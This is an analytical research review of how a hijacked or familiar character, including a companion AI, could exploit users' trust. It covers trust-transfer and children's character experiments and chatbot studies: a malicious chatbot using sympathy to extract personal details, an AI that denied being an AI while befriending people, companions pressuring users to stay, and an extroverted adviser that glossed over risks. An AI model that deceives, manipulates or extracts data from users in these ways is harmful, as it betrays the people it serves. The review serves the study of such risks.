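The recorded hijackings differ in too many ways to show what a familiar character adds to an attack. Experiments can keep the message the same and change only who delivers it, so they can separate a character's influence from the size of its audience. The stakes in these experiments are much lower, however, since participants stack cups, choose a snack or say whether they would buy a laptop.

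### Linked websites

Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, planned the basic experiment on trust transfer, a laptop-shopping task that Stewart and Zhang later used. A trusted magazine's pages would contain no link, one link or several links to fictitious sellers. A seller's site might also show a picture of a building to suggest that the seller had a physical shop. Stewart expected trust to transfer because people prefer their attitudes to be consistent. Someone who trusts the magazine and thinks it favours the seller would feel some discomfort distrusting the seller.

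Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, reports that a link from one organisation's website to an unknown organisation's site made people more likely to think the two did business together and were similar. People who thought this trusted the unknown site more, and people with more trust in the site were more willing to buy from it. A picture of a building also increased people's stated intention to buy.

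In Stewart and Zhang's pretest, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on how much the two sites seemed to deal with each other typically trusted the seller about 0.21 standard deviations more. Each standard deviation of trust went with a 0.29 standard deviation increase in intention to buy. Multiplying the two gives 0.06, so even people who saw a much closer connection between the sites were only slightly more inclined to buy because of it.

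Part of that small effect may not come from the link. The researchers randomly chose who saw a link, but they could not control who concluded that the magazine and the seller worked together. A person who thinks well of companies in general might both assume a partnership and trust the seller.

The presence of a link mattered more than the wording around it. People who saw any link scored 7.59 points higher on perceived dealings than those who saw none, while calling the other company a partner instead of an advertiser added only 1.80 points. A hijacker who posts a link from a mascot's account may therefore gain some trust for the linked site without inventing a partnership.

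Trust in well-known names seems harder to influence through the names listed with them. *Links Are Everywhere* reports a pilot for Stewart and Malaga (2003) in which 52 people rated a travel company that they found either alone or in a list. An unknown company's average trust score was about 54 in a list of famous companies, 49 alone and 46 in a list of other unknown ones. The pilot was too small to confirm that any two of these scores differed. For a famous travel company, the list made no detectable difference.

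### From a company to its chatbot

Many organisations now put their own name on a chatbot that runs on someone else's model. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had done this. The university had mainly changed the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's version more. They also thought that it was more private and that it made up fewer answers.

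The researchers suspect that the logo contributed, because people are likely to see a university as well-meaning and not very interested in profit. They cite earlier work in which customers' trust in a company's chatbot depended partly on their trust in the company. But everyone saw the same logo, and the two chatbots differed in other ways. The university kept chats out of model training, so users had some reason to feel safer. ChatGPT also displayed a reminder about mistakes below the text box, while the university displayed its warning only on the login page. Users of the university's chatbot may have noticed fewer errors because they saw no reminder while chatting.

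Some people trust an AI product before they have used it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among those who knew of Google's Gemini but didn't use it, 60% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The corresponding figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Anthropic's Claude. Zou, who works at the company Profound, thinks the famous names of Google and OpenAI plausibly explain the higher figures.

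Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three, 35 points more than among non-users, and Zou concludes that Claude has to earn trust through use. That may be partly right, but people also tend to choose assistants they already trust, so the gap doesn't show how much trust came from using Claude.

It is less clear how trust passes from one AI product to another. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that trust in a brand and attachment to a character can exist separately. Users might infer from a shared name that a new chatbot is competent and keeps their data safe, without feeling any affection for it. If so, a criminal who puts a famous company's name on a fake chatbot would benefit from the company's reputation, but would have to take over or closely copy an existing character to exploit users' attachment to it.

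### Elmo and the nesting cups

Toddlers find it hard to apply what they see on a screen to real objects. The Toy Book's *New Study Says Elmo Helps Toddlers’ Early Learning Skills* describes how Georgetown University researchers tested whether a familiar character helps. They divided 48 toddlers, all 21 months old, into three groups. One group watched a video of an Elmo puppet putting nesting cups inside one another, another watched an unknown puppet with the same Elmo-like voice do it, and the third saw no video. When the toddlers got their own cups, the Elmo group did significantly better than each of the other two.

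The Elmo-like voice was evidently not enough, which is slightly reassuring about impostors who copy only part of a persona. But these toddlers could see that the puppet wasn't Elmo, and a text-only chatbot has fewer features for an impostor to get wrong.

The toddlers may have learned more from Elmo without trusting him more. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* (Schroeder and Kirkorian, 2016) describes a theory that a familiar character leaves children more working memory for the lesson, because the children don't have to work out who is on the screen. In the paper's experiment, 44 preschoolers played or watched maths and biology games based on the television programme *Dinosaur Train*. Children who knew the characters learned no more than the others. Schroeder and Kirkorian suggest that the lessons in the games may have had too little in common with those in the programme.

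Elmo might also be a better teacher than the unknown puppet for reasons other than familiarity, such as his looks. Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by making a new character familiar. Starting at 18 months old, some toddlers spent three months watching videos of the character and playing with it. When it then demonstrated a similar task, they did better than toddlers who saw no demonstration. Toddlers who met the character only in the demonstration did not do better than those who saw none.

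In a related experiment, toddlers learned from a character personalised to them, but those with a character that wasn't personalised did not clearly outperform children who saw no video. These comparisons need care, because one group can clearly outperform the control group and another narrowly fail to even if the two groups hardly differ. Still, the results suggest that a few months can be enough to make a character more influential, and companion AIs can personalise their conversations far more than a toy can.

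The Georgetown group also had preschoolers play a maths game with a version of Dora the Explorer that responded to their answers. Children learned the game's maths rule best if they had a stronger parasocial relationship with Dora and her replies fit their answers. These relationships formed before the study, so some children may have done well because they had watched more educational television.

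### Stickers on food

Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences*, gave 40 children, mostly aged four to six, two identical portions of food. One packet had a sticker of Scooby-Doo, Dora or Shrek. The children said whether one portion tasted better, and then which they would choose as a snack.

| Food | Better with the character | Better without | Tasted the same | Chose the character's packet |
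|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham crackers | 55% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Gummy fruit snacks | 52.5% | 10% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Baby carrots | 50% | 25% | 25% | 72.5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the taste of carrots. At least 13 of the 35 children who chose the crackers with the character had not said that those crackers tasted better. A character can therefore change what people do without changing what they believe about the thing being offered.

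Fondness for the characters doesn't clearly explain these choices. Children who liked the characters more did not show a larger effect on taste, but the study was small and most children knew the characters well, so it could easily have missed a difference. The comparison packet had no sticker, so a bright picture of an unknown animal might also have worked. The experimenter also knew the purpose of the study and could have given the children unintended hints.

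Roberto and colleagues also mention a Sesame Workshop experiment in which children chose between a chocolate bar and broccoli. When there was no sticker, 78% chose the chocolate, but half chose the broccoli when it had an Elmo sticker on it.

A character adds less to a product that already appeals for another reason. In an experiment reported in Food in Canada's *Shrek, Lightning McQueen influence kids' food choices*, children liked the taste of a cereal called "Sugar Bits" more when the box had characters on it. When the cereal was called "Healthy Bits", the characters made no significant difference. This may be one reason the false SEC post moved the price of bitcoin without a character, since traders already found the news plausible.

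### Influencers

Much of the evidence on how media figures persuade adults comes from studies of influencers, who recommend products to their followers on social media. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. The outcomes include attitudes, engagement with posts and intention to buy, none of which measures actual purchases.

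*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* (2025) draws on 135 experiments. Influencers significantly increased engagement and the intention to buy, and worked better than celebrities, brand posts and computer-generated (virtual) influencers. The experiments show that the source of a recommendation matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the audience's bond with that source. Influencers may also be persuasive because they seem more independent than a company, or more like the person reading the post.

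The ranking is mildly reassuring about some AI characters, because a mascot account publishes a kind of brand post and a character chatbot has something in common with a virtual influencer. But neither comparison covers an AI companion that has talked privately with the same user for a year.

Other meta-analyses give less information about cause and effect. *Impact of Social Media Influencers on Customer Engagement and Purchase Intention* includes studies that report a correlation or a statistic convertible to one. An average of correlations cannot show whether people buy because they feel close to an influencer, or feel close to the influencer because they liked what they bought. The same doubt applies to the research summarised in *When TV neighbours become good friends*, where people with stronger parasocial bonds were more likely to get information from a character and to adopt the character's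 attitudes.

Publication bias could make all of these effects look larger than they are. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and combining more published studies doesn't recover the unpublished ones. The problem is worst in small studies because, with 40 or 50 participants, usually only a large difference is statistically significant, so published results tend to overestimate the effect. The children's experiments are vulnerable to this, although Schroeder and Kirkorian published a result in which familiarity made no difference.

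### When a trusted character does wrong

A bond with a character may protect its reputation after it behaves badly, or it may make people feel more betrayed. Sandra Robinson's study of employees, described earlier, supports the first possibility. But the marketing scholars Yany Grégoire and Robert Fisher found that after a service failure, customers who had a stronger relationship with the company felt more betrayed if it then treated them unfairly. Feeling betrayed led customers to retaliate.

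A character's personality may also affect how people react when it lets them down. The marketing scholars Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel set up an online photo service and gave it either a sincere or an exciting personality. Some participants later learned that the service had lost their photo album. Their relationships with the sincere brand suffered, while those with the exciting brand showed signs of revival. Elmo and most companion AIs are closer to the sincere kind, so their audiences might react worse to a breach of trust than fans of a cheeky mascot would.

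These findings partly fit together if trust makes people slower to conclude that something is wrong but makes that conclusion more painful when they reach it. If so, loyal users of a hijacked character would excuse the intruder's behavior the longest and suffer the most afterwards. This doesn't explain why the more trusting employees in Robinson's study also lost less trust after noticing a breach. Perhaps they thought the breach was minor or that their employer couldn't avoid it.

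After unwelcome updates, many companion users blamed the company and defended the character. A hijacking gives people an even better reason to excuse the character, because someone else really did write the messages. Responding this way could let users keep a relationship they value, but it would leave the persona just as useful to the next intruder. When the operator itself manipulates users, there is no outsider to blame, so users who find out may feel more betrayed.

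### Requests that don't suit the character

The endorsements in these experiments mostly suited the source that made them. For example, a computing magazine linked to a laptop seller, and a puppet for toddlers played with cups. But a hijacker often wants something the character would never ask for.

Two small studies hint that a character has less influence when it fits poorly with the food or lesson it is paired with. The stickers worked least well on carrots, where children rarely see cartoon characters, though children may also have stronger opinions about carrots. Knowing the *Dinosaur Train* characters didn't help children with lessons unlike the programme's. If fit matters, little of people's trust in Elmo would have carried over to the abuse his hijacker posted, while a token named after Grimace could have been mistaken for a fast-food promotion.

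An unnoticed hijacking might transfer more trust than a link does. Stewart's participants had to infer that one organisation vouched for another, and some probably doubted it. Users of a hijacked companion don't have to make that inference, because they think the request comes from the character they already trust.

An unusual request may make users suspicious even when it comes in the character's normal voice. If a companion that has never mentioned money suddenly says it needs $700, many users will find this odd, however affectionately it asks.

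How much a person could lose also matters. A child who chose the packet with Shrek on it got the same carrots as a child who chose the plain one, so neither lost anything by the choice. By the reasoning of Mayer and colleagues, trust that decides such a choice may not be enough when a person could lose a lot. The experiments are therefore a better guide to small requests than to large payments, though a small request, such as one for a secret, can still do harm.

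## Experiments on disclosure and compliance with chatbots

A chatbot can ask for small personal details during an ordinary conversation. Since 2025, several research teams have given people chatbots with different manners and measured what they disclosed, believed or did. These experiments resemble the hijacking of a trusted character more closely than the experiments with stickers on carrots do. But in all but one of them, participants knew the chatbot for about an hour or less, so they mostly test the effect of a friendly manner rather than trust built up over time.

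### Getting people to talk about themselves

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Each ran on one of three language models and followed one of four strategies:

- The benign chatbot simply chatted.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details at every turn.
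- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked for details.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same but added sympathy. It validated the user's feelings, offered support, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, and assured the user of confidentiality.

Participants chose their own topics and learned only afterwards that the researchers were studying how much they disclosed. They most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health problems.

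The benign chatbot rarely asked for anything and collected almost nothing. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly more, and the direct and user-benefit chatbots collected significantly more than the reciprocal one. The user-benefit chatbot is a better comparison than the benign one for judging the effect of sympathy, because it asked about as often as the reciprocal chatbot and lacked only the sympathy. On that comparison, sympathy reduced the number of details people gave.

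The reciprocal chatbot seems to have elicited more truthful details than the user-benefit and direct ones. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of participants who admitted giving false information and found 40 whose answers were demonstrably false, mostly because the answers contradicted the participants' records on the recruitment platform. Of these 40, 17 had talked to the user-benefit chatbot, 16 to the direct one, 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the benign one. The main count treats an invented name the same as a real one, so it overstates how much useful information the user-benefit and direct chatbots obtained. It is unclear whether those two would still have obtained more than the others if every false answer were excluded.

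Participants also rated the reciprocal chatbot as less risky than the other two data-collecting chatbots, and trusted it about as much as the benign one. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbot. One participant felt "interrogated" by the direct chatbot. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal one, though a few people found its stories about others inauthentic.

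For these reasons, Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner". A hijacker who expects to lose control of a character within hours might still prefer blunt questions, which produce more answers at once, but one who hopes to keep control for months has more to gain from users who suspect nothing.

Much of the disclosure may have had little to do with either approach. The researchers also gave some people a form asking for the same kind of information in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of them disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots. People seem much more likely to disclose information when asked in conversation, even rudely.

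The reciprocal chatbot promised confidentiality, much as the Eiliko robot and a Character.AI "therapist" did. The experiment can't show how much this promise contributed, because it always came with the sympathy and the stories.

### A week with a hidden AI

Only one experiment gave people time to get to know their conversation partner, and it grew out of research on romance scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced to take part. These workers befriend victims by text over weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, they must hand the conversation to a senior operator, who asks for the money.

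This changes who controls the persona in the middle of a relationship, and the victim presumably believes the same person is still writing. The gangs do it routinely, so victims must keep trusting the persona after the handover often enough for it to be profitable. The comparison with a hijacked companion is imperfect, because the gang invented the persona for this purpose and can pass on everything the victim has said to the next writer.

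Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could befriend people by having 22 participants text with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. Both partners followed a similar plan for building a platonic friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

About 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if people in general trusted the two equally). The AI scored higher on emotional trust and felt connection, but the difference in reliability scores was not statistically significant.

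The seemingly large gap in compliance is between about 10 people who installed the AI's app and 4 who installed the human's. The researchers give no test result for it. Since the same people received both requests, the usual test for such data would find a significant difference at the conventional threshold only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

The requests also differed in the app recommended (a puzzle app from the human, a productivity app from the AI) and in the pretext, so some participants may just have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted with participants as part of their jobs. They received only about a quarter of the participants' messages, and the AI received the rest. A scammer with months of practice might have done better than they did.

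More importantly, no participant knew that one partner was an AI. Some had doubts, and one who asked accepted the AI's denial and wrote after the experiment, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Users of a companion AI know that it is artificial. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about an AI that poses as a human, like the version of Billie that Bue knew, but only indirect evidence about companion AIs.

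The study also can't show how much the week of friendship increased compliance, because no participant received the request from a stranger. If a fifth of people would install an app for any stranger who asked politely, the human partners gained nothing from seven days of conversation. A comparison group that received the request on the first day would have shown whether the week made a difference.

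The friendly stage of such a scam is hard to detect automatically. The researchers ran 250 simulated conversations from this stage through three companies' moderation tools, which flagged some of them, but every flag was a mistake. One tool classified a friendly joke as harassment.

### Warmth without acquaintance

Three experiments from 2026 tested how a chatbot's warmth or personality affects people in a single conversation, and their results are mostly null or mixed. If a warm manner were enough to make people comply, a hijacker would have little need for a character people already know.

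In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Everyone received the same arguments, but some chatbots added praise and emojis, some explained them through the participant's job or hobbies, and some did both.

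The plain chatbot was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and references to the participant's background alone each reduced the chatbot's effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A chatbot that combined the two did about as well as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise may have made the chatbot look less competent or revealed that it was trying to persuade, but they didn't test either explanation.

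The evidence that warmth backfires is weak. The effect was smaller than the sample could reliably detect, and it was no longer significant after controlling for the length and readability of the answers. The experiment is stronger evidence that a few emojis and compliments don't make a chatbot much more persuasive.

Neither change had a detectable effect on people's decisions. Whatever the chatbot's manner, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. A chatbot with no history, charm or familiar name could therefore lead most people who had accepted expert advice to abandon it. The city was fictional, however, and participants might have been harder to persuade if they had to live behind its flood barrier.

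Participants who had more trust in the chatbot's competence lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it lost less. The second result would count against the claim that attachment leads to compliance, but the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The researchers also measured trust after the decision, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

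#### Whether people check

The same team also recorded whether people checked what a chatbot told them. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions. A chatbot showed them an answer to each question, and its answers were wrong half the time. For the question of which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, for example, the wrong answer was a mosquito and the right one was a tigress. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

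The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer from the chatbot were about twice as high if the chatbot was warm (p = 0.030). But warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right, how often they agreed with the chatbot overall, or whether they checked its answers. Agreeing with more wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean making more mistakes, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could pick another wrong one.

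The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement, which makes the positive result more credible. But it was the only significant effect of warmth in their eight main analyses. If the analyses were independent and warmth had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

Checking seemed to depend much more on the person than on the chatbot. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to visit outside sources. This fits the idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude, but it concerns trust in chatbots generally, not in one familiar character. If checking is largely a habit, making a companion colder might leave people who never check almost as exposed as before.

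#### Giving to a gloomy chatbot

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, asked 360 people to talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decide how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The researchers compared eight chatbot personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational arguments.

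Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet donated slightly more, though this difference was only borderline significant. The paper suggests that people may have donated to feel better. If so, a request can work without any increase in trust. Some companion apps similarly keep users talking by making them angry.

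However, participants who felt one point closer to their chatbot gave about €1 more, and those who trusted it more also gave more. These correlations may not mean that closeness increased donations. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to give, so donating could have improved their opinion of it. People who care about wildlife may also have liked any chatbot that raised money for it. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' personalities but not the participants' feelings, so the null result is stronger evidence than the correlations.

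Three minutes may be too short for a personality to matter. Participants also didn't always notice the intended personality. In a separate check, people correctly recognised an optimistic or pessimistic attitude 89% of the time, but an authoritative or submissive style only 59% of the time.

### A cheerful financial adviser

A character's manner can also do harm by changing what the character tells people. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) asked 31 people to play investors with particular goals, such as steady dividends. Each person discussed four shares with an extroverted AI adviser and four with a conscientious one, then ranked the shares. The study compared these rankings with an expert's, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship.

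| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser, out of 7 | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Emotional trust, all participants, out of 7 | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Emotional trust when both advisers had understood the investor's goals, out of 7 | 5.24 | 4.71 |

People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser. They made somewhat worse choices with it, but the researchers report no significant difference in quality. Emotional trust in the extroverted adviser was significantly higher only in the smaller group where both advisers had understood the investor's goals. With 31 people, chance could explain much of these results. Later papers, including *The Decision to Verify*, are only partly right to cite the experiment as evidence that people trusted the worse adviser more.

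The explanation for the worse choices is still plausible. The extroverted adviser talked up each share's good points and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced view. The experiment therefore changed the content of the advice as well as its tone. An operator that makes a character more cheerful because users like it could unintentionally make its advice worse, and users might not notice.

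A second group of 29 people also struggled to judge their advisers. They trusted an adviser that knew their investment goals about as much as one that didn't. When the informed adviser had misunderstood the goals, people's rankings tended to run opposite to the expert's. Investors with money at stake might have asked harder questions, but the participants had volunteered because they were interested in investing.

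### Does information or rapport persuade?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that information persuades people more than a personal approach does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. In the persuasion groups, chatbots running on 19 language models used randomly chosen strategies in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

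A chatbot whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. One that focused on facts and evidence moved them by about 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experiences, is the strategy most like Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot, and it did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.

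The facts didn't have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after talking to one of the models, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. A hijacker who spread a false story through a popular character could therefore influence its audience for weeks after the owner recovered the account, unless a correction reached the same people.

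Other research on personal tailoring is mixed. In their review of the evidence for the flood experiment, Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which a personalised version of GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did. They also describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which tailoring appeared to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues compared tailored and untailored chatbots and found no significant difference. An earlier study by Costello and colleagues had no such comparison, because the chatbot tailored every persuasive conversation. Some of the persuasion attributed to personalisation may therefore have come from the arguments themselves.

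These results are a reasonable objection to the idea that AI characters are dangerous because people bond with them. If an unfamiliar chatbot with plausible facts can change people's minds in nine minutes, weaker attachment may do little to protect them from false claims. The fake disk-space advice on ChatGPT's and Grok's websites also worked without a bond.

But building rapport in a short chat is different from having a relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had no history with the chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether the same facts would persuade people more if they came from a companion they had used for two years. Tailoring based on a short questionnaire is also a poor approximation of the tailoring possible for a character that remembers events such as a user's divorce.

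Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting them to do something. People usually want reasons before they change their minds about taxes, but a friend can get them to try an app without giving much of a reason. Information and rapport may also work at different points in an attack. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, sympathy did not increase the number of answers, but it made people less suspicious of the questions. A hijacker might use rapport to keep users from checking and information to convince them.

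### The missing experiment

We know of no trial in which people bond with a character they know to be an AI and then receive a harmful request from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, but the trial measured attachment, not compliance with a harmful request.

The closest evidence on long relationships comes from users' own accounts. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion AIs describe pressure to reassure their companions and to stay in the relationship or return to it. One woman said her companion kept asking "over and over" whether she really loved him. Users who described such pleas said they felt obliged to look after the companion.

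Unlike Gressel and colleagues' participants, these people knew they were talking to an AI. Their accounts make it plausible that an AI can create a sense of duty even in people who know it is an AI. But the companions mostly asked for affection and attention, not money. The accounts also include no comparison with people who had a weaker bond or a less demanding companion.

A trial could fill the gap by randomly assigning people to spend several weeks with either a warm character or a plain one. Half of each group would then receive a request from the chatbot they knew, and the other half would receive the same request from an unfamiliar one. If people complied more with the familiar chatbot, the difference would measure how much familiarity increases compliance. If that difference were larger for the warm character, the bond with the character would probably account for some of the effect.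 The researchers could also secretly switch the model behind the character for some participants and record who noticed.

By the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 900 people per group to detect a fall in compliance from 5% to 2.5%, as in the invented companion example. About 40 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as 46% versus 18%. A trial with 22 people would almost certainly miss the smaller effect.

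The ethical problem is harder to solve, because researchers would have to encourage a bond and then exploit it, and some participants might be lonely people who valued the character. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to a week partly for this reason. They also replaced the demand for money with a harmless app, and a trial that did the same would not test for large losses. A companion company could instead ask existing users to agree in advance to occasional safety drills, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. But users who agreed might become more alert than the rest, and the company might not want to publish the results.

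The table shows what the existing experiments varied and measured.

| Experiment | People and contact | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 502 people, one chat | How the chatbot sought personal details, and the model | Details disclosed, perceived risk and trust | Sympathy drew fewer details than blunter requests but aroused less suspicion |
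| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people, seven days | An AI or a human partner, both presented as human | Trust, and installing a harmless app | More trust in the AI, and 46% compliance against 18% |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | 407 people, one chat | Warmth and references to the person's background | Confidence in experts, a budget decision and trust | Each change alone weakened persuasion, with no detectable effect on decisions |
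| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | 199 people, six questions | Warmth, and whether the answer was right | Agreement, accuracy and checking | More agreement with wrong answers, but no significant effect on accuracy or checking |
| Genç and colleagues | 360 people, three minutes | Attitude, authority and reasoning | Virtual donations, trust and closeness | No significant difference in donations between personalities |
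| Takayanagi and colleagues | 31 people, two advisers each | An extroverted or conscientious adviser | Choice of shares, trust and willingness to use the adviser | People preferred the extroverted adviser despite somewhat worse choices |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 people, nine minutes on average | Model, training, strategy and tailoring | Political opinions and the accuracy of claims | Information persuaded most, and tailoring added little |

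## Trials of weaker attachment

A company could try to protect users from a hijacked character by making the character less warm in advance. This works only if a less warm persona weakens users' attachment and if less attached users are less likely to do what the character asks. Researchers have tested the effect on attachment in large randomised trials, but have hardly tested whether users become less likely to comply.

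### A dial for warmth

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

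Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how much the AI sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking AI invites a bond, for instance by simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself and seeming personally invested in the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these at a chosen point inside the model. The team trained its vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that invited a bond with one that avoided it. Adding the vector made the model warm and sociable, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

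The researchers could make the model warmer or colder by any amount. They randomly assigned people to one of five settings: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the model's normal behavior), 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

The researchers could have told the model in words to be warm or cold, but users can undo such instructions by asking for a different manner. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the behaviour of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, and that of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. If a company uses only written instructions to make its character less warm, devoted users may therefore talk the character back into being affectionate.

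### How much attachment fell

The table compares the two warm settings, taken together, with the two cold ones. Each scale runs from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference between warm and cold models |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.40 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.04 |
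| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts (self-disclosure) | +2.47 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 |

All of these differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant. They are good evidence that a persona's manner affects attachment, but most are modest, and on average people still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

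A test of behaviour gave a less clear result. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were roughly twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. But the warm and cold models did not differ significantly, because many people said goodbye to the coldest model too.

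Attachment peaked at a warmth of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people find lavish displays of emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grade the replies of 100 models, and estimated from the grades that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28. If they are right, a new owner who wanted users to become more attached would only have to make a typical model slightly warmer. A company that wanted users to become less attached would have to make it colder, but the averages in the table don't show how much lowering warmth from 0.28 to 0 would reduce attachment.

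A cold model also slowed attachment but did not prevent it. Separation distress rose in every group by an average of about two points a week, with most of the increase in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of each week grew over the month while ratings of the AI fell. To show how much the warm models contributed, the researchers calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one extra person to be harmed. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups.

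About four more people in every 100 showed this pattern with warm models than with cold ones, or one extra person for every 23. The difference was about nine in every 100, or one in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one. If the first figure applied to a companion AI with a million users, a cold persona instead of a warm one would spare about 43,000 of them this pattern.

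However, "harm" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and a slight change could be enough to fit it, because they classified people by whether their ratings rose or fell.

### What an intruder would still find

The trial gives less reason to think that colder models would reduce what users disclose. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts with the AI at 68.2 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the other signs of attachment were between 42 and 50. Comfort was high in every group, and the warm models raised it by less than 2.5 points. An intruder who stole the cold models' conversations might therefore learn nearly as much as one who stole the warm models', although the question was about comfort, not what people had revealed.

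The topic mattered more than the AI's manner. People who discussed emotional subjects felt 6.66 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who discussed politics, and they relied on the AI 8.61 points more. Both gaps grew over the month. A cold character that discusses emotional subjects may therefore gather more secrets than a warm one that discusses politics.

Memory made little difference to how participants felt about the AI. For half of them, the AI received summaries of earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half, but they didn't like it any better and rated it only about three points higher as a friend. Warm models without a memory also seemed to remember more than cold ones did. An operator might therefore be able to store less about its users, and leave less for a thief to steal, without making the character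 much less appealing. But a month of short chats may be too little to tell, since some companion users have shared years of their lives with their AI.

After a month, users of warm models were also about five points more inclined than users of cold ones to believe that AI is conscious or has feelings. That belief could make it harder to ignore a hijacked companion that begs for help.
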